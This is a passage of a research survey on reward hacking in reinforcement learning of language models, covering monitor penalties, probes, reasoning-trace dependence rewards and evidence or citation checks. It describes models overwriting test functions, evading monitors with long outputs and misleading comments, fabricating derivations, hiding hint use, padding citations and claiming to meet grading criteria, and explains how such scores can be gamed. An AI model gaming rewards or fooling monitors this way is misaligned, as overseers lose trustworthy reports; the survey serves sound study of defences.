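Screening leaves some hacking because it allows related behaviour to grow. A correct solution that also replaces the test function doesn't count as a hack, so it stays in the update and is rewarded. The model therefore keeps learning to write its own tests, which is most of what the hack requires. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise finds that removing prohibited responses doesn't reliably stop hacking. In its experiments on a number puzzle, ordinary GRPO raised the hack rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.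 A penalty based on the model's internal representations suppressed the hacking, but a similar penalty using a random direction in those representations made no difference.

Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results. A monitor made to err 10% of the time, used as a penalty, left an average of 15% hacking because one of its three runs learned the hack. The size of the penalty explains this failure. In this environment, a wrong program in the right format earns 0.5 and an undetected hack earns 3.5. The penalty is 3, so a monitor that catches 90% of hacks leaves them with an average reward of

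0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is still better than a wrong program, which is what the model mostly writes when it doesn't hack. To remove the advantage at a detection rate d, the penalty has to exceed 3/d, or about 3.33 here. *Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4, which would bring the average down to −0.1, but a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor wrongly flags honest work.

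Overall accuracy didn't predict which monitors would succeed. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate during training. Yet when it was used as a penalty, hacking ended at 0% and no run learned the hack. The post suggests that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. That would fit the weakness found in screening, since a monitor that also flags attempts to replace the test function removes the behaviour that leads to hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. As a penalty it still gave some protection, but coding performance clearly suffered. When its flags were used for screening instead, two of three runs learned the hack.

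Too much screening can itself cause a breakout. If a monitor discards 230 of 256 responses, 13 undetected hacks make up half of the remaining 26 and dominate the update. In one run, the model's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was least accurate on long responses. In another, code comments that misdescribed the code were more common among the hacks that escaped the probe. The post treats both as tentative signs that the models had learned to evade their monitors. Misleading comments would be a particular problem for exposure, because comments are the part of a response most likely to reassure a human reader.

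Inoculation prompting was also tested on the benchmark. This method adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removes it afterwards, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. The protection was partial and varied widely between runs, and the prompt that protected best also lowered coding performance most.

Other methods change the training update, as Jia and colleagues do, but target hacking directly. *From Rebound to Remedy* presents a method that scores each response along an internal direction associated with hacking and lowers the advantage of responses that score above average. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the update to directions seen in training runs without hacking. They report that this delays the model's use of the shortcut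 on mathematics problems.

### Why the results are not like for like

The hack rates invite a ranking in which the mediation methods come last:

| Method | Model and task | Hacking without the method | Hacking with the method | Extra information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT Gradient | Gemma 3 4B and 12B, code repair | Lookup tables keep rising | Lookup tables keep rising | None |
| Prompt KL regularisation | Three tasks | Up to 100% | Under 3% | The reference model's predictions |
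| Penalty, perfect monitor | Qwen3-4B, programming | 79% | About 0% | The true tests |
| Screening, perfect monitor | Qwen3-4B, programming | 79% | 0.9% | The true tests |
| Penalty, 90% accurate monitor | Qwen3-4B, programming | 79% | 15% | The true tests, with errors added |
| Penalty, probe | Qwen3-4B, programming | 79% | 0% | Labelled examples of the hack |

The perfect monitor shouldn't be ranked with the other methods. It subtracts 3 points from the reward for a hack, which leaves 0.5, the same as for any other wrong program. That is nearly the reward the model would have received if the true tests had been used from the start. The result shows that correcting the reward removes the hack, but a developer who had the true tests could have used them instead. The probe is more realistic, but its training examples came from models that had already learned to hack, so a developer would need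 to know about the loophole first, which CoT Gradient doesn't require.

The experiments also measure different things. In code repair, a hack is a lookup table in the submitted program, while in the benchmark it is a program that passes its own tests and fails the real ones. The benchmark ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, so there was no separate reasoning trace whose disclosures could be compared with Jia and colleagues' results.

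Prompt KL regularisation is the closest match to CoT Gradient, since neither requires a monitor or a better reward. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same hackable task with each method and with both together, and record the hack rate and the share of hacks visible in the trace. The share of visible hacks would matter even if the hack rate stayed under 3%, because a 3% rate in a training run with 50,000 responses is 1,500 hacks, and prompt KL regularisation gives the model no reason to reveal any of them.

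## Training experiments that reward the answer's dependence on the reasoning

CoT Gradient and the masks change how training updates the weights but not the reward. Other methods make the answer's dependence on the reasoning trace part of the training objective. The model can still take its answer directly from the prompt, but it does better in training when a test shows that the trace affected the answer. Several of these methods improve accuracy, but it is less clear that they protect against reward hacking, because a model can also earn a reward for dependence in unintended ways.

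### FRODO

The earliest of these methods is FRODO, which Paul and colleagues built on their measurements of direct and indirect effects. They had GPT-4 alter each problem so that its answer changed, then measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced either the original problem with the altered one or the original reasoning trace with the one written for the altered problem. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, who is also a sea god. For GPT-4 on StrategyQA, swapping the trace (the indirect effect) lowered accuracy by 40.0 points, and swapping the question (the direct effect) lowered it by 22.2.

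FRODO trains two small models. The first writes traces and learns by DPO to prefer correct ones to irrelevant ones and to ones that argue for another answer. The second reads the problem and a trace and gives the answer. Let C′ be a trace that argues for a different answer A′, and let h be the model's raw score for an answer before conversion to a probability. The second model's loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

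−ln Pr(A | P, C)

−ln Pr(A′ | P, C′)

max(0, 1 − [h(A | P, C) − h(A | P, C′)])

The second term teaches the model to follow a counterfactual trace, as one of CASE's training sets does. The third is a direct reward for the indirect effect. It falls to zero once the right answer scores at least one unit higher after the correct trace than after the counterfactual one. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would train the reverse and is presumably a slip.)

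On four question sets, FRODO was 2 to 3 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and scored 4.5 points higher on how reliably its answers changed when the reasoning trace changed. The second gain is in the behavior that the loss trained. FRODO's training also had no reward that a model could earn by taking a shortcut.

### CE-PO

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, CE-PO, scores each of three links: prompt to trace, trace to answer, and prompt to answer.

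1. For each link, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the representation of each earlier token would alter the log-probability of the later text. The result is a matrix of gradients, called a Jacobian.
2. From the prompt-to-answer matrix, it subtracts the part that resembles influence passing through the trace.
3. It shuffles the earlier tokens four times, recomputes the matrices, and removes from the originals the directions that dominate the shuffled versions. Shuffling destroys the meaning but keeps length and word frequency, so these directions should reflect superficial features.
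4. It converts each matrix into a score S between 0 and 1, the share of the matrix's total squared size that lies along its strongest direction.

The reward combines the three scores with g, the similarity between the model's answer and the reference answer, as measured by a standard tool called BERTScore:

R = (0.7g^p + 0.1S(P, C)^p + 0.1S(C, A)^p + 0.1S(P, A)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average. Wang, Huang and colleagues use p = 0.2, which makes a single low score reduce the reward more. If g is 0.9 and all three scores are 0.5, the reward is 0.76. If the trace-to-answer score then drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.67, whereas the ordinary weighted average would fall only from 0.78 to 0.74.

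This reward is a poor guard against bypasses for two reasons. First, S measures how concentrated an influence is, not how strong it is. Dividing every entry of a matrix by 1,000 leaves its score unchanged, so a trace that barely affects the answer can score as well as one that determines it. Second, the reward includes S(P, A), so it favours a concentrated direct influence of the prompt on the answer. A mediation constraint is meant to remove that direct influence.

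The paper reports that CE-PO raises accuracy by 5.49 percentage points on average, and by up to 9.58, over four test sets covering arithmetic, causal questions, law and logic. Its detailed results show that both figures are relative to the models before any reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most, rising from 35.98% to 45.56%. Compared with the same algorithms with BERTScore as the only reward, CE-PO's average gain across the five models is about 4.8 points.

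The claim that CE-PO reduces reward hacking rests on response lengths and on the effects of removing parts of the reward. No experiment planted a shortcut or used hidden tests. When Wang, Huang and colleagues left out the shuffling step, the responses of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grew to nearly the 2,048-token limit, whereas they stayed well below it when the step was included. Dropping any one of the three links from the reward left Llama-3-8B with an average accuracy of 28% to 32%, compared with 43.6% before training. But a Llama-3-8B model rewarded for BERTScore alone wrote responses about as long as the untrained model's. The influence scores therefore seem to have caused the runaway length, which the shuffling step then corrected.

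### Cutting the trace or scrambling it

Other dependence scores alter the trace and observe the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the trace off at a series of points, as TRACE does. Let p(t) be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading the first fraction t of the trace. Their measure of causal importance is

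average over t of JS(p(t), p(1))

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 bit when they don't overlap. They also measure sufficiency. They delete the answer from the trace, have GPT-4o mini work out the answer from what is left, both with and without the question, and score 1 if the two results agree.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. When they rewarded only the answer, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both scores ended near zero, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. This fits Shen and colleagues' analysis of traces that the answer doesn't need. Adding either score to the reward generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same.

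Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that cutting a trace removes information as well as disrupting the reasoning. A model might change its answer only because the cut deleted the line that contained it. They therefore keep every line and shuffle the order. Let ℓ(C) be the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, given the prompt and the trace C, and let C̃₁ and C̃₂ be two scrambled copies:

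score = ℓ(C) − ½[ℓ(C̃₁) + ℓ(C̃₂)]

The algorithm ranks the correct responses to each prompt by this score and adjusts their reward of 1 by between −0.3 and +0.3. Wrong answers get no adjustment, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

A frozen copy of the original model computes ℓ, so the score measures how the order of the lines affects that copy rather than the model in training. If the trained model took its answer straight from the prompt, its score wouldn't fall, provided that its trace would have led the original model to the same answer.

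Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. To measure faithfulness, they took questions the model had answered correctly and added hints pointing to wrong answers. When the model switched to the hinted answer, a language model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The sycophancy column gives the rate at which models deferred to hints, so lower is better.

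| Added to the outcome reward | Accuracy on unseen puzzles (%) | Hints acknowledged (%) | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.0 | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Nothing | 41.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Answer changes when the trace is cut | 34.2 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Causal importance | 34.2 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Answer changes when the trace contains errors | 43.0 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Sufficiency | 43.8 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
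| CRoS | 46.8 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

CRoS scores highest on both accuracy and acknowledgement. Its lead in accuracy is less certain than it looks in the table, because each figure comes from 500 problems. On a larger set of 2,500, CRoS scored 44.9% and the plain outcome reward scored 43.6%. CRoS kept its lead in acknowledgement under a stricter test that counted only traces naming the hint's source or the answer it provided (26.0%, against 13.3% for the outcome reward).

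In one question, the models had to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The correct answer is 0.234375, but a hint in the prompt's metadata gave 0.24609375. The model rewarded for changing its answer when the trace contains errors wrote the correct product, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave the hinted number as the result, which is a fabricated derivation. The CRoS model took a disclosed shortcut: it calculated 0.234375, wrote that the metadata suggested another answer, and adopted that answer.

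CRoS had serious side effects for anyone worried about shortcuts. It had the highest sycophancy rate of all and made the model less likely to decline questions it should not answer. On one set of unsolvable questions, the refusal rate was 11.3% before training, 7.6% after outcome training and 4.0% after CRoS. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be inherent to relying on the trace, since a model that writes down a candidate answer then carries it into its response.

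Combining two columns of the table weakens the faithfulness result further. If the rates cover comparable questions, the CRoS model followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 14% of cases (21.8% × 0.66), compared with about 11% for the model trained on outcomes alone. The CRoS model acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed, but it followed so many more that it may also have followed more without acknowledging them. Yu, Chen and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work, and the hints appeared only in testing, so the model could not learn to earn reward from them.

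### Earning a dependence score with a shortcut

The main objection to all of these methods is that a model can also hack the reward for dependence. In the arithmetic task, for example, a model could write the professor's guess, 42, in its trace, add padding, and then always read its answer from the trace. Changing the number in the trace would change the answer, so the model would get the highest possible score on a test like FRODO's without doing any arithmetic.

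Other tests treat the same behaviour differently. The table assumes that the trace is cut after each number of lines from 0 to 9, and that the model answers 42 only if the trace contains it.

| Trace | Answer changes with the number | Causal importance (bits) | Scrambling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in line 1, repeated in line 10 | Yes | 0.1 | Near 0 |
| Padding, with the guess only in line 10 | Yes | 1.0 | Near 0 |
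| Invented running total that ends in the guess | Yes | Up to 1.0 | Can be high |
| Honest running total | Yes | Up to 1.0 | Can be high |

Cutting the trace detects the early copy, since nine of the ten cuts leave the answer in place. But the model can raise its score tenfold by withholding the number until the last line, which makes the trace less informative. Scrambling detects both plain copies, because a reader can find the number wherever it appears. It can't reliably distinguish an invented running total from a genuine one, since the order of the lines matters equally in both.

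An experiment in *CRoS* supports the first part of this. Yu, Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence revealing the answer into otherwise unchanged traces and varied its position. The score based on cutting ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the position, while the scrambling score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12.

The result in training was cruder than the padded copy. Under the two rewards based on cutting, the average trace shrank from 1,890 tokens to about 350 and 316, and only 27% and 30% of traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under CRoS. Yu, Chen and colleagues think these models learned to leave out useful information, so that each forced answer was closer to a random guess and more likely to change. Under the reward for reacting to inserted errors, the share of steps that tried out a calculation on a number puzzle fell from 80% to 31%. A model that explores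 and corrects itself will recover from an inserted error, which counts against it under this reward.

These results conflict with those of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who found that rewarding causal importance kept accuracy steady and made traces more concrete. The studies differ in model, training tasks and whether the test puzzles were new, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict. Together, they show that rewarding the same score can improve reasoning in one setting and degrade it in another.

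CRoS's bonus could in principle change which policy earns the most reward. In the earlier comparison, the shortcut of using the professor's guess was right 75% of the time and honest arithmetic 60%. If correct honest derivations always ranked above correct shortcuts, honest solving could earn up to 0.60 × 1.3 = 0.78 and the shortcut as little as 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.53. But if invented running totals rank as high as real ones, the bonuses cancel on average and the shortcut still earns more, at 0.75 compared with 0.60.

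### Three ways to make the score harder to game

One option is to combine measures that have different weaknesses. Adding sufficiency to the causal-importance reward lengthened traces from 316 to 1,376 tokens and raised accuracy from 34.2% to 38.2%, still below the 41.8% from the outcome reward alone. Combining measures doesn't help where they share a weakness. For example, an invented running total is sufficient as well as causally important, because a reader who doesn't check the steps reaches the same answer from it.

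Another is to keep some measure out of training and use it only as a check. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues worried that a model rewarded for sufficiency would copy the question into its trace, so that the second model no longer needed to see the question. They evaluated the trained models with a stricter version of the measure, which first removes paraphrases of the question from the trace. The score still rose, which is good evidence that copying didn't explain the gain. The acknowledgement test in *CRoS* served the same purpose and gave a worse result. Models trained with any of the four older rewards acknowledged hints less often than models given outcome training. A separate check stays useful only while it has little influence on training. A developer who tries many training recipes and keeps whichever passes is also optimising for the check, though more slowly.

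Developers can also avoid using a dependence score, for instance by changing the update, as Jia and colleagues do, or by giving the model better examples before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where causal importance had ended near zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 traces, without the answers, from a stronger model. After ordinary reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. No score rewarded the appearance of dependence, but nothing in this method would stop the model from later drifting towards a shortcut.

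### Telling the reward model what drove the answer

The experiments described so far scored the reasoning trace's effect on the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested whether the shortcut itself affected the answer, in settings where the model had instructions not to use it.

In the "Math Book" setting, Llama 3.1 8B answers an algebra question with a small book of solved problems in the prompt. The book includes the solution to that question, but the prompt forbids using the solutions. In "BiasQA", the model chooses between a male and a female pronoun in a sentence that mentions someone's profession, and is instructed not to rely on stereotypes.

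The untrained model already broke the first rule. Its accuracy was 74.8% with the solution in the book and 56.7% with an unrelated solution in its place, yet it acknowledged using the book in only 1.6% of responses. A reward model then made the problem worse. It reads only the prompt and the response, so it had no information about which answers came from the book, and it gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the book and lower scores to those that acknowledged using it.

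Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model information about whether the cue affected the answer. For each response, they ran the model again with the cue changed, either by replacing the solution or by making the profession neutral. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response before scoring it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A narrower version added the sentence only if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer with the cue and not without it. They then used the reward model's rankings as preference data for DPO. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, which are those where the model gave the right or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present and didn't mention the cue. Each result is a majority vote over 16 responses.

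| Setting and size of reward model | Before DPO | Ordinary reward model | Sentence added if the answer changed | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 8B | 27.6 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 29.9 |
| Math Book, 27B | 27.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 34.3 |
| BiasQA, 8B | 12.7 | 12.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| BiasQA, 27B | 12.7 | 26.0 | 11.1 | 15.2 |

Preference training raised the rate in three of the four rows, and the added sentence lowered it in all of them. The added sentence helped in 14 of 16 comparisons when results from single most-likely responses are also counted. In Math Book, though, the rate stayed above its level before training.

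The majority votes also show that the improvement in Math Book didn't come from disclosure, because the acknowledgement rate was zero under every method. With the 27B reward model, the added sentence left accuracy at 92.9% when the solution was present and raised it from 53.9% to 58.7% when the solution was absent. The model needed the book for fewer questions, but it may have gone on using the book just as much when it was there.

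Unlike a dependence score, this attribution can reveal a shortcut even when the model fabricates a derivation. If removing the solution from the prompt changes the answer, the reward model receives that information however good the trace looks. But a developer has to know what to remove, and a developer who knows that could often remove it before training.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

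In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model to write reasoning traces that let a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed prompt. They target this predictability instead of the answer's dependence on the reasoning.

Suppose a question has two options, and the prompt includes a line stating that a Stanford professor favours B. The model answers B, but it would answer A without that line. If its trace gives reasons for B on the merits, the simulator will predict B for the prompt without the line, and the trace counts as unfaithful. If the trace attributes the answer to the professor's view, the simulator can correctly predict A. A fabricated derivation fails this test even when every step looks sound, but it can pass the tests based on cutting and scrambling. A trace also fails if it attributes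 the answer to the professor's view when the model would have given the same answer without it.

When a trace fails the simulator's check, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to pass. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the faithful traces and less likely to produce the failed ones. Hase and Potts found this rewriting five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

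The simulator's score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it detects and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly leaves unflagged. Simple accuracy would be misleading because the training cues changed about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, so a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 65% of the time. Its geometric mean would be zero. Training raised the geometric mean by about 35 points. On more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points.

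The method leaves the model free to use the shortcut. Hase and Potts state that a trained model may defer to purported professors as much as before, so long as its trace reflects this. The reward also doesn't require the answer to depend on the reasoning, because a sentence that correctly reports the professor's influence earns the reward whether or not the answer depends on that sentence. The gains didn't carry over from cues for an answer to cues against one, which suggests that the models learned to report particular kinds of influence more than influence in general.

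## Training experiments that require evidence from outside the model

A model can earn a reward for relying on its reasoning trace even if the trace is false. Suppose a model asked to count the people in a photograph writes "two people stand by the car and one sits inside" and answers "three". The answer follows from the stated evidence, and under a mediation constraint it depends on nothing else. But if the model invented the three people, no test that uses only the trace and the answer can detect it.

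Grounding, the first of the four conditions for trusting a conclusion, is missing. Evidence is grounded if it is really present in the source it is attributed to. To reward grounding, a training scheme needs a check with access to the source. A program could search a document for a quotation, a judge could read the cited page, or a test could measure whether the answer changes when the source is altered.

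### What outputs cannot reveal

*Evidence-RL* (2026) analyses this problem for models that answer questions about images. It uses "grounded" in a different sense, to describe an answer that depends on the relevant part of the image. Let U be 1 if the model used that part and 0 if it took a shortcut, such as assuming that a car has four wheels.

The analysis starts from what the training process knows. Let B be the record of one training step: the training history, the prompt P (image and question), the answer A and the reward R. A step is evidence-closed if its training signal can be calculated from B. Such a signal adds nothing to what B already reveals about U:

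I(signal; U | B) = 0

This is true of any function of B, so it matters only if B itself reveals little about U. Suppose the reward is calculated from text alone. Among responses that give the same answer to the same question q, the reward can't favour those for which the model looked at the image:

I(R; U | q, A) = 0

A further result compares two whole models, one that looks and one that guesses. If both produce the same combinations of prompt, answer and reward equally often, any objective that averages some score φ of these three has the same value for both:

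E[φ(P, A, R)] for the model that looks = E[φ(P, A, R)] for the model that guesses

For example, if every car in the training photographs has four wheels, a model that counts wheels and a model that always answers "four" earn the same reward. Even a judge that sees the photographs can't tell from the answers which model counted. But if some photographs show a car with three wheels, an ordinary answer key gives the model that always answers "four" a lower reward than the one that counts. Adding such photographs is an alternative to auditing the model.

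An audit gets new information by altering the image and running the model again. If its result M is informative about U, it reduces the remaining uncertainty:

H(U | B, M) < H(U | B)

*Evidence-RL* assumes that the difference between the two sides, I(M; U | B), is positive, so the inequality only restates the assumption. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the definition of B, because if the training history includes the model's weights, B already determines most of what the audit would find. The argument makes more sense if B contains only what an observer who can't rerun the model would see. Experiments would then be needed to determine whether a particular audit is informative.

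### Hiding part of the image

The audit in *Evidence-RL* takes a labelled object in a photograph as the likely evidence and compares it with three other regions of the same size. For each region, it replaces the model's internal representation with the average of the surroundings and measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes:

s = ln Pr(A | P) − ln Pr(A | P with the region hidden)

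The margin m compares the drop for the evidence region with the drops for the other three:

m = tanh((s for the evidence region − mean s for the others) / standard deviation of s for the others)

Training multiplies the score for correctness by a factor g and adds a small bonus:

reward = correctness × g + 0.1m, where g = ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.2))

If hiding any region has the same effect, m is 0 and g is 0.5. If hiding the evidence region lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and hiding the others lowers it by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, m is about 0.91 and g is almost 1. In the paper's example, two responses correctly counted four wheels on a car. One assumed two at the front and two at the back, and scored 0.11. The other noticed one at the front, two at the back and a spare, and scored 0.78.

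On 500 counting questions, hiding the evidence region had the larger effect 63.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% when the whole image was blank. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the figures were 55.0% and 44.8%. The audit's results therefore depend on the image, but only weakly. Some of the failures may be cases where the model really was guessing.

The table gives average accuracy over nine test sets, in per cent.

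| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.7 | 60.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.2 | 67.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6 | 71.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.5 | 73.8 | 11.3 |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on the same data with a reward for correctness alone gave 61.2%, so the audit appears to add 12.6 points. This comparison probably overstates the audit's value. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored well below the older Qwen3-VL-8B, and training on correctness lowered its score on one set of university-level questions from 66.2% to 36.0%. A drop that large suggests the model was often giving answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. If so, some of the gain came from fixing the format.

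The clearest test of whether a model looks at an image instead of guessing is FREAK, a set of images that contradict common expectations. Training with the audit raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on FREAK from 12.2% to 26.4%. An earlier method, SophiaVL-R1, reached 24.2% by rewarding reasoning without testing whether it depends on the image, so an audit is evidently not the only way to make a model rely less on its expectations. None of the experiments planted a shortcut in the training data to see whether the audit would keep the model from using it.

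The model learned to hack one version of the audit, which averaged the margin over every token of the reasoning, by dropping the words that lowered the average. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the audit scored only the answer. When asked how many beds were in a picture, for example, the model wrote "The beds/2".

### An evidence line without evidence

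The prompts in *Evidence-RL* ask for a line of evidence before the answer. In one log, the question is whether an image contains a remote. The model writes "Evidence: no remote visible", answers "no" and earns the full reward of 1. The responses in this log come from before reinforcement learning, and the paper prints them to illustrate a separate problem, which is that GRPO gets no training signal when every response in a group earns the same reward. The paper gives neither the image nor the right answer, so readers can't check the evidence, which may well be true.

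Still, an evidence line can contain very little. In the log, "No remote visible" only restates the answer, and a model could write it without looking. If the model then read its answer from that line, mediation would be perfect even if it had never looked.

The audit doesn't fix this, because it tests whether the answer depends on the image, not whether the evidence line matches the image. In another log, three responses say that a sticker has two coloured elements that are not blue. One evidence line names orange, white and black, another names orange and green, and the third names yellow and green. All three responses earn a reward despite these contradictions, and the highest, 0.92, goes to the one that lists three colours but answers "2".

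*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to requiring evidence before a conclusion. The method tests the model's perception of an image separately and uses the average score to scale the update for its reasoning, so a model that misreads the image learns less from a correct guess. But because the score is averaged for each image, it doesn't show which responses used what the model saw. A model could pass the perception test and still reach its answer by a shortcut.

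### Rewarding a connected chain of sources

When a model uses written sources, a judge can compare its stated evidence with the original text. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents that search the web to answer questions with several hidden steps. A question might ask where a certain prizewinner's teacher was born, so the agent has to identify both people first. An agent rewarded only for the answer can skip steps and guess from the last clue or two.

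Before training, a language model splits each question into simple statements. A statement counts towards the reward if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent's response names every person, place or thing the statement refers to.
2. The pages the response cites support the statement.
3. A chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer.

A wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer earns

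0.7 + 0.3 × (share of statements that count / highest share in the group)

If a response satisfies four of ten statements and the best response in its group satisfies eight, it earns 0.85.

Across four test sets, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than one trained on answers alone, and a 30-billion-parameter agent was 2.6 points more accurate. When the agents could read twice as much text as in training, the gains grew to 8.0 and 6.0 points. Without the third condition, agents learned to find things that fitted single statements but had no connection to the answer, and the smaller agent's accuracy was 2.4 to 6.3 points lower on each of the four sets.

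The improvement in evidence was smaller. On a set of questions that all the agents could answer, the larger agent satisfied 5.2 of about 10 statements per question, compared with 4.0 when trained on answers alone and 4.5 before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also checked the judge by hand on ten responses and found it right on 95.1% of statements. Those responses were written before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't show how accurately the judge assesses an agent trained to satisfy it.

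An agent could guess an answer and then look for pages to support it. That would do little harm on these questions, since an answer that fits every clue is probably right even if the agent guessed it first. Guessing first matters more when the agent can choose which evidence to report.

### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

The simplest check is to have a program search the source for the quoted words. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was an early system that supported its answers with verbatim quotations from web pages. *ATTRICITE* (2026) applies a similar rule to scientific references, requiring the model's final choice to be a paper that it retrieved and that an academic index lists. This rules out invented references, but a model can still pass by citing a real source that has nothing to do with the claim, or by citing so many sources that one is bound to fit. Zhang and colleagues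 read at most 20 cited pages per response to prevent such excessive citation.

Checking whether the source supports the claim requires a reader, which during training is usually a language model. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) rates each statement as fully, partly or not supported by the cited text. Its instructions count a statement as fully supported if the text supports "most information in the statement", so a statement with one false detail can still get the top rating. Format and structure also make up 40% of the citation reward, so a model could earn that share even if none of its citations supported its statements.

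*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a training run on science questions in which the model increasingly asserted that its responses met the marking criteria. By step 600, 75.2% of responses contained such claims. When the same judge regraded these responses with an instruction not to reward mere claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a model given different preliminary training fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so not every model exploited the judge's weakness.

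Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward padding. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the decisions of programs that allow or block requests. They could calculate exactly which facts determined each decision. One reward checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. A sufficient set of facts stays sufficient when irrelevant ones are added, so a model can safely cite nearly everything.

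The model learned to cite irrelevant facts. Its score under that reward reached 0.940, while its true score, which also penalised irrelevant facts, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late response it cited eight facts when three were enough to decide the answer. If only those three are relevant, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.55. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871. Using a language model as judge did no measurable harm in this setting, unlike in *OPD Before RL*, so the danger depends on which mistakes the judge makes and whether the model can find outputs that trigger them.

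### Whether the model used the source

A citation can be real and supportive even though the model never used it. The usual test is to remove the source and run the model again. *SelfCite* (2025) rewards citations that are both necessary and sufficient for a claim:

necessity = ln Pr(claim | all text) − ln Pr(claim | all text except the citation)

sufficiency = ln Pr(claim | citation alone) − ln Pr(claim | all text)

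The terms for the full text cancel when added, so the reward is

ln Pr(claim | citation alone) − ln Pr(claim | all text except the citation)

*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a whole response for becoming less probable when a supporting document is removed. It multiplies this reward by a score for answering correctly, because otherwise a model could be "faithfully wrong", accurately reporting an incorrect document. On a test designed to exclude what models already know, this method improved accuracy by more than 3 points over comparable rewards.

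Removal tests measure a source's influence on the wording as well as on the conclusion. A sentence that begins "document 2 gives the date as" becomes much less probable without document 2, even if the model chose its answer for another reason. Tan and colleagues found that document numbers themselves consistently received high rewards. A model could therefore pass the test by mentioning its sources often, although a correction for length limits the benefit.

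Another test measures how easily added text can change which document a model cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), researchers inserted a statement from a model's answer into an unrelated document, and the model cited that document in 12% of 936 cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. They copied four words from each cited sentence into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, a model had cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. It switched to citing a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

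They tested a 7-billion-parameter model and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of citations that moved to the altered passage. Without the added words, the rate was zero.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
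| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

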